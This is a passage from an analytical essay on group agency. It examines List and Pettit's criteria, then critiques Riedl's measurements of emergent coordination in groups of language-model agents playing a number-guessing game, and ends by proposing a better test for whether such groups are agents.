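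He bases his argument for the reality of group agents on explanation. If we can't make sense of how a firm behaves without ascribing aims to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers firms and states but not the pedestrians on a street, because treating the pedestrians as an agent explains nothing. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as we can't explain its behavior without ascribing aims to the whole.

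List regards predictive success, the test that Dennett and Jørgensen and colleagues use, as good evidence, but not proof, that the three conditions hold. On his view, a one-agent model could predict a group's behaviour well even if the group lacked the states that the model ascribes to it.

Much of List's paper concerns blame. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap between harm and responsibility, and that autonomous AI systems will create similar gaps. He proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are engineered to be moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability for them. *Autonomous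 Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

### Inconsistent people

One objection to requiring consistency is that people don't meet the standard either. Many voters want lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit, yet we still regard them as agents. Pettit requires consistency only within feasible limits, which partly answers the objection, but this qualification is vague, and a sympathetic observer could use it to excuse inconsistency in almost any group.

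A better reply is that an agent must be able to correct its inconsistencies, even if it always has some. Pettit contrasts a political party with the public. A poll might show majorities for cutting taxes, for spending more on defence and for spending more on everything else. We can't reasonably criticize the public for this, since each person polled may be consistent and the public has no way of making its opinions consistent. If a party adopted the same three policies, we would expect it to drop one or explain itself.

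Pettit uses the ability to answer for one's views to distinguish persons from mere agents. He thinks groups that have it are persons, though "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". That is more than agency requires, since a dog can't defend its beliefs. For agency it should be enough that the group tends to revise its views when they clash with one another or with new evidence, and then acts on the revised views. (Tidying up isn't enough without the action. A program that deletes the older of two conflicting entries in a database corrects inconsistencies but has no aims.)

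We can test for this by giving a group its own contradictory decisions and watching what it does next. When the members are AI programs, the result needs careful interpretation, because the experimenter's software may be correcting the contradictions. If a script collects ten programs' votes on the premises and computes the verdict, the verdicts will always follow from the premises, whatever the programs are like. The workers' chairperson does the same job, but the workers can appoint another if the chairperson leaves. An experimenter could delete the script and see whether the programs detect any resulting contradictions in their decisions and find their own way to correct them.

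## What the scores show in groups of language-model agents

A script also links the ten agents in Riedl's guessing game, whose only contact is the feedback it gives them on their total. Each agent may guess any whole number from 0 to 50, and the main instructions recommend a halving search, in which an agent always guesses the midpoint of the range still open to it. Suppose the target is 55, the example on Riedl's project page, and all ten agents follow this method. They guess 25, 12 and 6, for totals of 250, 120 and 60, which are all too high. Then they guess 3, 4 and 5, for totals of 30, 40 and 50, which are all too low. Every agent has now learned that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, with no whole number in between, so the group's total can only alternate between 50 and 60. Five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6 would hit the target, but agents who all behave identically can't split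 up this way.

In preliminary runs with 7,150 groups of three to fifteen agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Riedl then ran 600 groups of ten agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He wrote three versions of the instructions and gave each version to 200 groups. The plain version contained only the rules and the advice about halving. The persona version also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third version added theory of mind, psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think. It kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

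### Scoring a short game

Riedl used the practical criterion and the pairwise version of emergence capacity, and added a test on three agents at a time. It asks how much their current guesses jointly reveal about the group's next error, V, and how much of that the best pair among them would miss:

$$I_3 = I(X^1_t, X^2_t, X^3_t; V_{t+1}), \qquad G_3 = I_3 - \max_{\text{pairs}} I(\text{pair}_t; V_{t+1}).$$

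Ten agents form 120 such triples, and he took the median over all of them. A high I₃ means the agents' guesses predict well how far off the group will be next. A positive G₃ means some of this information is available only from all three agents together.

The games are short, so Riedl sorted each variable into two categories, high and low. Even then, chance patterns distort the scores. Over 20 transitions between rounds, two unrelated high-or-low variables will appear to share about 0.036 bits of information on average under the simplest estimate. The practical criterion adds one such amount and subtracts ten, so a group with no structure would score about −0.32. Riedl used estimators that reduce this distortion and compared each group with shuffled copies of its own record.

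One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps each round's total but destroys the record of who guessed what, so it tests whether particular agents play particular roles. The other shuffle cuts the game into two-round blocks and reorders them in the same way for all agents, which destroys any order lasting longer than two rounds. Riedl's corrected score is the real score minus the median of the shuffled scores. In his most cautious version, he first removed each agent's trend over the game, because such trends, like the habits of the ten unconnected agents, can look like coordination. He also checked the results against a baseline of imaginary agents that follow the halving search exactly.

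A positive corrected score therefore means that a group scored higher than its shuffled copies. This is weaker than a positive uncorrected score, which guarantees emergence by the theorem of Rosas and colleagues. The highest corrected score that Riedl reports is 4.881. The uncorrected score can't exceed 1 bit when the group's error has only two categories, so the shuffled copies of that group must have scored −3.88 or lower.

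### The results for GPT-4.1

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, corrected (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃, corrected (p-value) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Groups that finished before round ten | 22% | 25% | 20% |

A low p-value means that a result this strong would be unlikely if there were no real effect. By the practical criterion, all three kinds of group scored higher than their shuffled copies, including the plain groups, which showed little coordination. Success rates didn't differ significantly among the three. Riedl's project page describes both emergence scores as significantly elevated in the theory-of-mind groups, but in the paper's main tests the evidence for a positive score is weakest in those groups.

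In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents' guesses helped to predict the group's next error, as measured by I₃, while in the other groups the corrected I₃ was around zero. Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about others moved the groups from a chaotic state into a stable one. The correction relies on shuffling two-round blocks, which may exaggerate this contrast. A group that strictly alternates between 50 and 60 is perfectly predictable, but its blocks are all alike, so shuffling them changes nothing and its corrected I₃ is zero. Since Riedl describes the plain and persona groups as falling into oscillation, some of them may have been more predictable than their corrected values indicate.

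G₃ was around zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so pairs of agents carried nearly all the information that triples did. Riedl calls their collective state robust but informationally redundant. The groups he describes as an integrated unit are thus the ones in which redundancy matters most, which fits the low scores of parts that move in unison. Riedl and Rosas suggest that researchers consider the redundancy correction by Sas and colleagues, which reversed the ranking of the rigid mill and the loose flock and might also reverse the ranking of these groups.

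The agents in the theory-of-mind groups also differed more from one another. Some regularly guessed higher or changed their guesses faster than others. Their written reasoning refers to possible teammates. For example, one agent wrote that if someone else picks 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". Neither the particular characters nor how varied they were made a detectable difference to success.

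### Few significant groups, one significant pool

When Riedl tested each group separately, only about 3.5% had a practical criterion significantly above that of their shuffled copies at the 0.05 level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Yet when he combined the tests, the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. He doesn't explain how the two results fit together, though he does discuss how hard it is to estimate information from so few rounds.

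The figures are compatible because the pooled test, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds up weak evidence. It computes

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{600} \ln p_i,$$

which averages 1,200 when there is no effect, with a standard deviation of 49. Suppose that every group had a p-value of 0.2. None would be significant alone, but F would be 1,931, about fifteen standard deviations above what chance predicts. A small push in the same direction in most groups can therefore give a decisive total.

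So the pooled test supports a claim about the population of groups, but it doesn't show that any one group is emergent, which someone would need to show to call that group an agent. It also adds up small faults in the comparison as readily as small effects. Removing the agents' trends lowered the median corrected score over all groups from 0.187 to 0.073, so more than half of it came from trends, though the remainder was still clearly above zero. The pairwise measure does better on single groups, since about 32% of them passed it.

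The pairwise result depends on the baseline, however. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed trends, the plain and persona groups passed the test for emergence capacity and the theory-of-mind groups failed it (p = 0.991). When he used the halving-search baseline instead, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). He considers the second baseline stricter and thinks it isolates real cooperation. His argument is reasonable, but a positive score that depends on the choice of baseline is weak evidence that the group is an agent.

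### Synergy and success

A game ends when the group hits the target, so failing groups play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds to keep this difference from making synergy look harmful. About 23% of groups had finished by then, so he reweighted the rest.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl reports that each strengthens the benefit of the other by 27%, which corresponds to e^0.24 = 1.27. He argues that a group needs both agreement on the target, which redundancy reflects, and a useful division of labour, which synergy reflects. This fits the example of the target 55, where the agents have to respond to the same feedback but not all in the same way.

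He also estimated whether the theory-of-mind instruction improved performance by raising synergy. The estimated effect was a 3.4 percentage point increase in the chance of success (p = 0.053), with a confidence interval that starts at zero. In Pigozzi and Levin's study of single neural networks, by contrast, how the emergence score changed early in training predicted the final reward on its own. The two studies used different measures, but the guessing game shows that we can't carry this result over from a network's neurons to a group of agents.

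### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models.

| Model | Success: plain | Persona | Theory of mind | Practical criterion, pooled p | I₃, pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 |

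Emergence capacity was significant for all four models in the pooled groups. The results in the last two columns, which pool all three sets of instructions, are more mixed. Gemini's groups succeeded most often, but their pooled practical criterion was not significant. Their corrected scores were positive, however, in the persona and theory-of-mind groups.

I₃ did not track success either. It was highly significant for the small Llama model, whose groups nearly always failed, and absent for Qwen3, whose groups solved the task more often than not. Like the second group of voters, a group can be predictable while it misses the target, which weakens Riedl's reading of I₃ as a sign that agents have organized themselves around the shared goal.

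Qwen3 agents, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, got stuck on feedback that seemed contradictory, such as 8 being too low and 9 too high. They often realized that other agents might have changed their guesses, but they couldn't check and kept repeating the same reasoning. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". He reduced it by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering, so part of the stability of these groups comes from the instructions.

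Riedl warns against reading much into the scores. He writes that synergy is a structural property of how parts relate to a whole, and that it doesn't imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness. Simple learning agents and basic models of how behaviour spreads produce it too. He also notes that his results come from a single task.

### Comparisons with people

The closest independent check is *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, in which Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) ran the same game with four language models and compared them with earlier recordings of people. Groups had two to seventeen players, and each session had ten games of up to fifteen rounds. In half the games, the players also learned how far off the total was.

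This extra feedback allows a test of how groups correct themselves. If a group is 20 too high, the ideal response is to lower the total by 20, which gives a slope of −1. Human groups had an average slope of −0.767, so they corrected too little. Model groups averaged −1.386, so a group that was 20 too high would tend to end up about 8 too low. People usually solved the game faster with the extra feedback, but the models gained little and often did worse.

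In the larger human groups, 19% of players kept the same guess throughout a game with numerical feedback, leaving the others to adjust, but no language-model agent did this. With high-or-low feedback, human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game, while no model showed a clear improvement, even though its agents could see the results of all earlier games.

These results don't contradict Riedl's, because Maini and colleagues tested neither his personas nor his theory-of-mind instructions, and they measured behaviour instead of synergy. But the results show how groups can fail to form a division of labour even when their members have strong reason to. Maini and colleagues also trained another model to keep its guess more often, so training can change the habit of switching. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate differently.

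Other studies measure agreement. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, examine whether agents choosing between two opinions settle on one by following the majority. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* simulates 7,500 discussions in which agents label text, and reports that their outputs varied along fewer dimensions as the rounds went on. Such agreement is successful coordination, but it tends to lower the practical criterion, as with the parts in unison.

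### Do the groups pursue a goal?

Causation is less of a problem here than with the clerk's lamps, because the group's total affects what the group does next. The script computes the feedback from the total, and the agents adjust their next guesses to that feedback. But this loop runs through the experimenter's software. Ten heaters in one hall, each with its own thermostat, would also respond to a temperature they jointly produce, and few people would call them an agent.

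Most groups of the more capable models found the targets that Riedl drew at random, which is some evidence of goal-directedness in the group. Luck doesn't explain their success, since ten agents guessing at random would hit a target of 55 in only about one round in four million. But ten separate agents who each want to hit the target would explain it equally well. Every agent was instructed to pursue this goal, and those in the theory-of-mind groups were also instructed to complement the others. What Riedl calls goal-directed complementarity could therefore be ten agents following their instructions.

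A single agent choosing all ten numbers would know their total in every round, so it could find any target from 0 to 500 within nine rounds by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets. Only 23% of Riedl's groups had finished by then, and the theory-of-mind groups did no better than the rest. The main version of Jørgensen and colleagues' theory requires us to model a group as one agent that acts optimally, and that model is wrong for more than three-quarters of these groups. A model of an agent that makes mistakes might do better, but nobody has compared one with a model of ten separate agents. Riedl's experiment also never changed the goal or the rules during a game, so we can't tell from it whether a group would adapt as a single agent would.

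### Do they maintain themselves or hold views?

The groups do nothing to keep themselves going. Hitting the target ends the game, and with it the group.

The agents might still maintain something smaller, such as their division of labour. Riedl's within-round shuffle suggests that it matters which agent makes which guess, and that these differences last. But the shuffle only rearranges the record of a finished game, so it doesn't show what the other agents would do if one left. The prompts also repeat each agent's persona every round, so the experimenter helps preserve the roles that the personas encourage.

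The case for shared, consistent beliefs is even weaker. After totals of 50 and 60, the feedback implies that the target is between 51 and 59. No agent knows this, because no agent knows the totals or even how many others are playing. Only the experimenter's log contains both the totals and the feedback. When a group returns to 50, it repeats a total that earlier feedback has ruled out, and it has no procedure for detecting this. One could use Riedl's existing records to count how often each group's total falls outside the range that earlier feedback left open. A group that believed what its evidence implied and acted on that belief would never produce such a total.

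### An experiment that would test for agency

A better experiment would run the game for 60 rounds and ask the agents to hold the total on target once they had found it. It would use Riedl's three sets of instructions and compute the emergence scores over the first 20 rounds. In a control version, the ten agents would receive feedback recorded from a different group's game. Their actions could not affect this feedback, so if they scored as high as groups receiving feedback from their own game, the score would reflect only a shared signal.

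After round 20, the experimenter would change the target's rule without telling the agents, for example by counting five of the ten guesses double. If five agents had been guessing 5 and five guessing 6, their total would rise from 55 to 85 when the sixes counted double. A group that pursues the target should then look for a new combination. In some groups, the script would return "correct" whatever the total, and agents that adjust their guesses to reach the target should then stop adjusting.

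Ten separate agents might pass both tests, so the experiment also needs a conflict between the group and its members. Suppose each agent earns a private bonus for repeating its previous guess, and the total is slightly too low. A single decision-maker who wanted to hit the target and keep as many bonuses as possible would raise one agent's guess and leave the other nine unchanged. Separate agents who cared mostly about their own bonuses would all wait for someone else to raise their guess, while those who cared mostly about the target would all raise their guesses at once and overshoot. The number of agents that change their guesses therefore helps distinguish a single decision-maker from separate agents, and it is easy to record.

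After round 40, the experimenter would replace one agent with a new copy that has no memory of the game. Suppose the replaced agent was guessing 10 and the other nine are guessing 5. The newcomer will probably start at 25, which raises the total to 70. If the group maintains its division of labour, the nine will keep guessing 5 while the newcomer lowers its guess to 10. If all ten change their guesses, the total will start swinging again. In some groups, the newcomer should instead get its predecessor's full record, to show how much of the disturbance comes from the lost memory.

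Finally, researchers would use the early rounds to fit three models: one agent that chooses all ten guesses, ten agents that each have only their own record, and a model without aims that extrapolates from recent totals. Each model would then predict what new groups do after the changes. If the one-agent model gave the observed totals a typical probability of 1/8 and the model without aims gave them 1/32, including the aim would improve prediction by 2 bits per round. To justify treating the group as one agent, the one-agent model would also have to predict about as well as the ten-agent model, particularly in rounds where the bonuses and the target conflict.

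With a few hundred groups, researchers could then check whether those with high emergence scores in the first 20 rounds pass these tests more often than the others. The results would provide estimates of how often groups that are agents score high and how often groups that aren't agents do, which are the two frequencies required to apply Bayes's rule to the kind of group in dispute.
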